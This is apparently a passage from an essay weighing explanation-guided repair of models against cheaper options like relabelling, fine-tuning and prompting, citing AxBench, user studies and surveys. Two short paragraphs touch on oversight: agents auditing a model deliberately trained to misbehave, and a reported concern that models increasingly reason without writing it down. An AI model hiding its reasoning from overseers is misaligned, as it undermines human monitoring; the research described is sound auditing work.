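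The ratings could be used to test the edit procedure. If GPT-4o removed them from reviews and BERT's probabilities fell, the null result for evaluative words would be more credible. Attribution could also help find cues like these ratings. Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that integrated gradients placed a number from 1 to 10 among the five highest-scoring words in 78% of the reviews with ratings, compared with 1.7% for randomly chosen words.

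## Deciding whether explanation-guided repair is worth its cost

A team that repairs a model with the help of an explanation could have spent the same time on something simpler. These are the main options:

| Option | What the team must know first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Correct wrong labels | Which labels are wrong | Does not help where the labels were right |
| Add examples of the failing phenomenon and fine-tune | Which phenomenon fails | The new examples may contain the old shortcut |
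| Change the prompt | What a good answer looks like | Works only on models that follow instructions |
| Switch to a stronger model | How the new model does on the same kind of text | May cost more to run and have shortcuts of its own |
| Use an explanation to design a repair | Which cue or internal feature causes the errors | Needs the most diagnosis and can still fail |

Only the last option needs an attribution score or an internal feature. A team can learn that it needs more examples with negation just by grouping the errors.

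Correcting labels is a sensible first step. Suppose 30 of the 100 errors in the earlier worked example are labelling mistakes, and annotators find no mistakes among the answers marked correct. Measured accuracy then rises from 90% to 93% without any change to the model, and the team has 30 fewer errors to explain.

The options that take less work did well in several of the experiments described so far. Switching from BERT to RoBERTa helped more with word-overlap errors than UNMASK's best repair of BERT. In toxicity detection, training on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments produced about as large a gain as using UNMASK's groups. For inference, ordinary new examples worked as well as edited ones.

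SHIFT, which repaired a profession classifier by switching off its gender features, is the best counterexample, because reweighting the training data could not have helped. But training on balanced data worked slightly better, so a team that can get biographies of female professors should probably train on them instead.

### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

The most direct comparison with simpler methods concerns steering, which changes a language model's activations while it writes to give its answer some property. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether various methods could make two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their answers, even if the instruction had nothing to do with bridges.

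The experiment used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in each model. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 training responses that contained it, and the Gemma model supplied 72 ordinary responses. A language model then gave every steered answer three grades from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so one low grade reduces it sharply. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, while grades of 2, 2 and 0 give 0.

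Wu and colleagues also measured how well most of the methods detect a concept in a text. The detection figures are AUCs.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT, a light form of fine-tuning | 0.741 | – |
| LoRA, another light form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained to detect and steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
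| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with the training examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Word counts | – | 0.914 |

Prompting scored highest overall, and it needed no access to the model's activations. It led only on the larger model, where it scored about 1.07, while LoReFT did just as well on the smaller one. The comparison was fair to the steering methods, since Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the best on half of the instructions, and scored it on the other half.

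The two autoencoder rows show that detection is a poor guide to steering. Using labelled examples to choose the feature raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. In the triage study, features that were active for hazards likewise did not improve the answers. The high score for word counts also suggests that the detection task was fairly easy. Wu and colleagues expected word counts to benefit from statistical quirks in text that a language model had written.

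Wu and colleagues attribute the autoencoders' poor results partly to the automatic descriptions of their features, which tend to focus on single words. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed this up in *Steering LLMs?* by selecting and labelling features with a supervised procedure. Their autoencoders came close to LoRA on the same benchmark, a substantial improvement, although LoRA itself scored well below prompting in the original results. They also found that steering may work well without keeping the number of active features very low, so it is less likely that the triage autoencoder failed only because so many of its features were active.

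AxBench is good evidence against using autoencoders to add something to a model's answers, but weaker evidence about repair, which usually means removing the influence of a cue. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment on stopping a model from using regular expressions, a notation for text patterns, in its code. In that experiment, no rival method controlled the model better than autoencoders without doing more damage to its other abilities. Prompting also does not help a team whose classifier is a BERT model, because BERT does not follow instructions.

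### People who debug with explanations

Comparisons of methods leave out the person who has to interpret the explanation. In 2020, Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 to learn how they used two interpretability tools, one of them SHAP, to find common problems with a model. Few could accurately describe what the tools displayed. According to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), many participants did not understand what a SHAP analysis represents but still used it to decide whether the model was ready for deployment.

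Later work is not much more encouraging. Kaur (2024) cites several studies in which practitioners and lay users over-trusted such tools or misjudged the data and the model despite having them. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) tested 46 people using either LIME or SHAP. About three quarters said the explanations did not give them enough information to deal with a new example. Six said SHAP's information about misclassified examples had confused them more.

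The same study found fewer signs of overconfidence. Participants who felt confident with SHAP also tended to answer correctly, and those with more experience in machine learning did better. The danger may therefore be greatest for people who have a tool but little training in it. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) cites a 2015 study by Kulesza and colleagues as evidence that people debug a model better when they correctly understand how it works. That supports using explanations when people understand them correctly, which few of the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study did.

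To choose how to debug, a team needs a comparison between people who see explanations and people who see only a list of the model's errors. Kaur and colleagues compared two tools, and the 2023 study compared LIME with SHAP, so neither can show whether explanations reveal more faults than the errors alone. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiment with dog pictures, some people did judge classifiers without explanations, but they rated how likely they were to recommend each one, which doesn't measure whether they could find its faults.

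The missing comparison would not be hard to run. Researchers could plant five shortcuts in a text classifier, then show half of a group of developers 100 errors and the other half the same errors with highlighted words. They would count how many planted shortcuts each developer found and how many false ones each reported, since each false report can lead to an unnecessary repair.

Some of the best evidence that explanations help find faults comes from experiments in which AI agents do the debugging. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from the description. They then gave the descriptions to agents investigating a model deliberately trained to misbehave. These agents outperformed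 the baselines and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

That is an advantage over methods that search the training data, which many developers cannot obtain. However, the benchmark tests diagnosis, and a correct diagnosis can still lead to a bad repair. The training also rewards descriptions from which the second copy can reconstruct the activation, without explicitly rewarding faithfulness. A description could accurately report information that the model holds but does not use.

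### Influence on ideas and on models

Interpretability research could also help indirectly, by changing how people build models. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, measured its influence on the rest of NLP. They built a network of 185,384 papers, made up of every paper from two leading conferences between 2018 and 2023, the papers these cited, and the papers that cited them. They also surveyed 138 people, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability or analysis.

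Interpretability research has clearly influenced ideas in other areas. Most citations of interpretability papers came from those areas, and a randomly chosen interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of being cited more than a random machine translation paper. Among respondents who worked on other topics, 60% said interpretability research gave them ideas, and 65% said it changed their view of what models can do.

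The evidence of changes to models is more mixed. Mosbach and colleagues examined 456 papers automatically labeled as strongly influenced by the most-cited interpretability papers. More than 33% of those from other areas proposed new methods. But of the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability, which mostly introduced popular models, methods and datasets, 28 showed no strong influence from any interpretability paper. The researchers conclude that interpretability findings probably did not drive this work.

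Even the 33% is weak evidence about explanation-guided repair, because Mosbach and colleagues counted any paper that aims at a deeper understanding of NLP systems, including papers on datasets that measure stereotypes. If someone designs a method to reduce bias and cites such a dataset, that counts as influence, even though nobody has explained a prediction.

Most survey respondents thought that progress over the previous five years would have been slower but still possible without interpretability research. People who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than others did, perhaps because they know the average paper better, while outsiders mostly read the famous ones. One respondent objected that the survey covered whether the research was useful at all, but not how it compared with other uses of the same time and money. A team considering a repair needs to make that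 comparison too.

PhD students made up 41.3% of the respondents, and only one respondent was an industry practitioner who did not do research. The 2026 survey in *Position* is closer to practice but small. It asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that used an explainability method, and 18 of them had wanted to debug a model.

Fifteen of the 34 respondents said the explanations had helped significantly, and another 11 said moderately. But 15 said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight had either not checked faithfulness or assumed it. More respondents had chosen their method for its ease of use (18) than for the rigorous research behind it (10). People who cannot tell good explanations from bad ones are not in a strong position to say that the explanations helped. The survey also notes that people with good experiences may have been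 more likely to respond.

The research literature offers these practitioners little guidance. The same paper used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three large machine learning conferences and found that 77% proposed a new method, while only 11% included a study with users. The model's answers matched a human check 88% of the time, but the check covered only 25 answers.

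### Disagreements about what counts as success

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* proposes judging interpretability research by the actions it makes possible. It rates work on concreteness (how precisely the action is specified) and validation (how well the evidence shows that the action works). SHIFT is high on both. El-Sayed and colleagues' remedies for errors on Arabic tweets are fairly concrete but unvalidated. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* also criticises researchers for "grading on a curve", which means comparing interpretability methods only with each other, and recommends comparing them with prompting and fine-tuning instead.

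Hullman, in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, replies that such proposals leave the task too vague. An experiment may show that explanations raised accuracy by a few points, but readers can't tell whether that is a lot unless they know how much improvement was possible. Decision theory requires a researcher to specify five things:

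- the possible states of the world, such as whether a model relies on a shortcut
- the actions available
- the information that the person sees
- a rule for scoring each action in each state
- how often each state occurs together with each piece of information

A researcher can then calculate the value of the information by subtracting the best score achievable without it from the best score achievable with it.

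The same calculation can help a team decide whether a diagnosis is worthwhile. Suppose its model does badly on negated pairs, with a 60% chance that the cause is the "not" shortcut and a 40% chance that it is a more general problem with negation. A targeted repair adds 6 points of accuracy if the shortcut is the cause and nothing otherwise. Collecting more varied examples adds 3 points in either case.

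| Diagnosis | What the team does | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | Targeted repair | 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 points |
| Always right | Whichever option suits the cause | 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.8 points |
| Right 80% of the time | Whichever option suits the diagnosis | 0.48 × 6 + 0.44 × 3 = 4.2 points |

In the last row, 0.48 is the chance that the shortcut is the cause and the diagnosis identifies it, and 0.44 is the chance that the team collects examples. Even a perfect diagnosis is worth only 1.2 points, and one that is wrong a fifth of the time is worth half that. If the team were already 95% sure that the shortcut was the cause, a perfect diagnosis would be worth 0.15 points, and the team should go straight to the repair.

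Hullman also points out that researchers often score participants in user studies without telling them the scoring rule. In the experiment with planted shortcuts, for example, developers who believe they should find as many faults as possible will look careless if the researchers subtract points for false reports. Asking participants how likely they think the model is to have the fault also helps, because their answers can show whether they misread the explanation or understood it and then made a poor decision.

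Hullman argues that typical explanations can't raise the best achievable score, because they only rearrange information that an ideal reasoner could already get from the inputs. That holds when the reasoner knows how the model behaves, but a developer debugging an unfamiliar model is still trying to find that out. For that developer, an attribution method that runs the model 2,000 times on altered texts provides information that one text and its label do not contain.

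Other researchers reject usefulness as the main test. Some respondents to Mosbach and colleagues' survey said interpretability is worth doing as science, and one wrote, "It's cool! That's enough for me." David Bau, an interpretability researcher, argued in 2025 for following curiosity because nobody can yet predict which techniques will be useful.

This disagreement is smaller than it looks. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* accepts that exploratory work has value and does not ask for immediate applications, and *Position* exempts research mainly aimed at understanding how networks work. Bau's argument is a good reason to fund varied research projects, but it doesn't give a team with a faulty classifier any reason to choose an autoencoder over 500 new training examples.

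*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* argues that practical tests also improve the science, because an application gives evidence that a finding reflects the model's real behaviour. This is only partly true, since the two research groups that studied negation gave different accounts of it and both produced a working repair.

Some of the largest interpretability teams have moved towards practical work. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring its progress on them. Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had mainly pursued a complete understanding of how networks work, but now gives more weight to research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It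 continues some basic science.

A change of priorities does not prove that the methods work, but one of Lindsey's reasons for it bears on whether they are worth the effort. The easy way to find out why a language model misbehaved is to read its output and written reasoning. Lindsey expects this to become less reliable as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at such unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models. If reading the text becomes less reliable, interpretability methods can become worth the extra effort even if they don't improve. This matters less for a small classifier, which doesn't write out its reasoning.

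### Testing a finished repair

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* recommends checking that a method beats standard baselines, works across random seeds and does not damage other abilities. The failures in earlier experiments suggest some further checks. A team can test a finished repair in six ways:

1. **Fresh errors of the same kind.** Collect new texts that contain the phenomenon and run both versions of the model on them. The errors that led to the diagnosis are no use here. The old model got all of them wrong, so any change can only improve the score.
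2. **A second dataset.** Choose one that people collected in a different way, because a dataset with the same shortcut will reward a model for keeping it.
3. **Several seeds.** Train the original and the repaired model at least five times each. If the repair edits a finished model, repeat the choice of features with different samples of text.
4. **A random change of the same size.** Switch off the same number of random features, delete equally common words, or add the same number of ordinary examples.
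5. **New errors.** Count the answers that were right before the repair and are wrong after it, and check whether they include any especially harmful mistakes.
6. **The cheapest rival.** Give the simplest alternative at least as much care as the repair, including the same effort on choosing its settings.

It makes sense to try the cheapest rival before starting the diagnosis, since it may solve the problem.

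Random seeds can change the result more than many teams expect. Suppose five runs of the original model, each with a different seed, score 62, 66, 59, 64 and 61 on new negated pairs, and five runs of the repaired model score 66, 70, 63, 69 and 67. The average gain is 4.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6 to 8.6. A team that trained each model only once could have seen a result between a loss of 3 points and a gain of 11.

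Now suppose that another team has repaired its "not" model by disabling internal features. Its cheapest rival is to write 500 new negated pairs and fine-tune the original model on them. The results, averaged over several runs, are as follows:

| Test | Original | Random change | Repair | 500 new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new negated pairs that are not contradictions | 48% | 51% | 66% | 64% |
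| Accuracy on a second dataset | 70% | 70% | 72% | 75% |
| Right answers that became wrong | – | 2.0% | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| Hours of work | – | – | 45 | 12 |

The repair did much better than the random change on negated pairs, so the explanation probably identified features that matter. But the 500 new pairs worked nearly as well on negation and better on the second dataset. They also turned fewer correct answers into wrong ones and took about a quarter of the time, so the team should use them. If it could not have obtained them, for instance because the texts were patient records it was not allowed to copy, the repair would be the better choice on the same figures.
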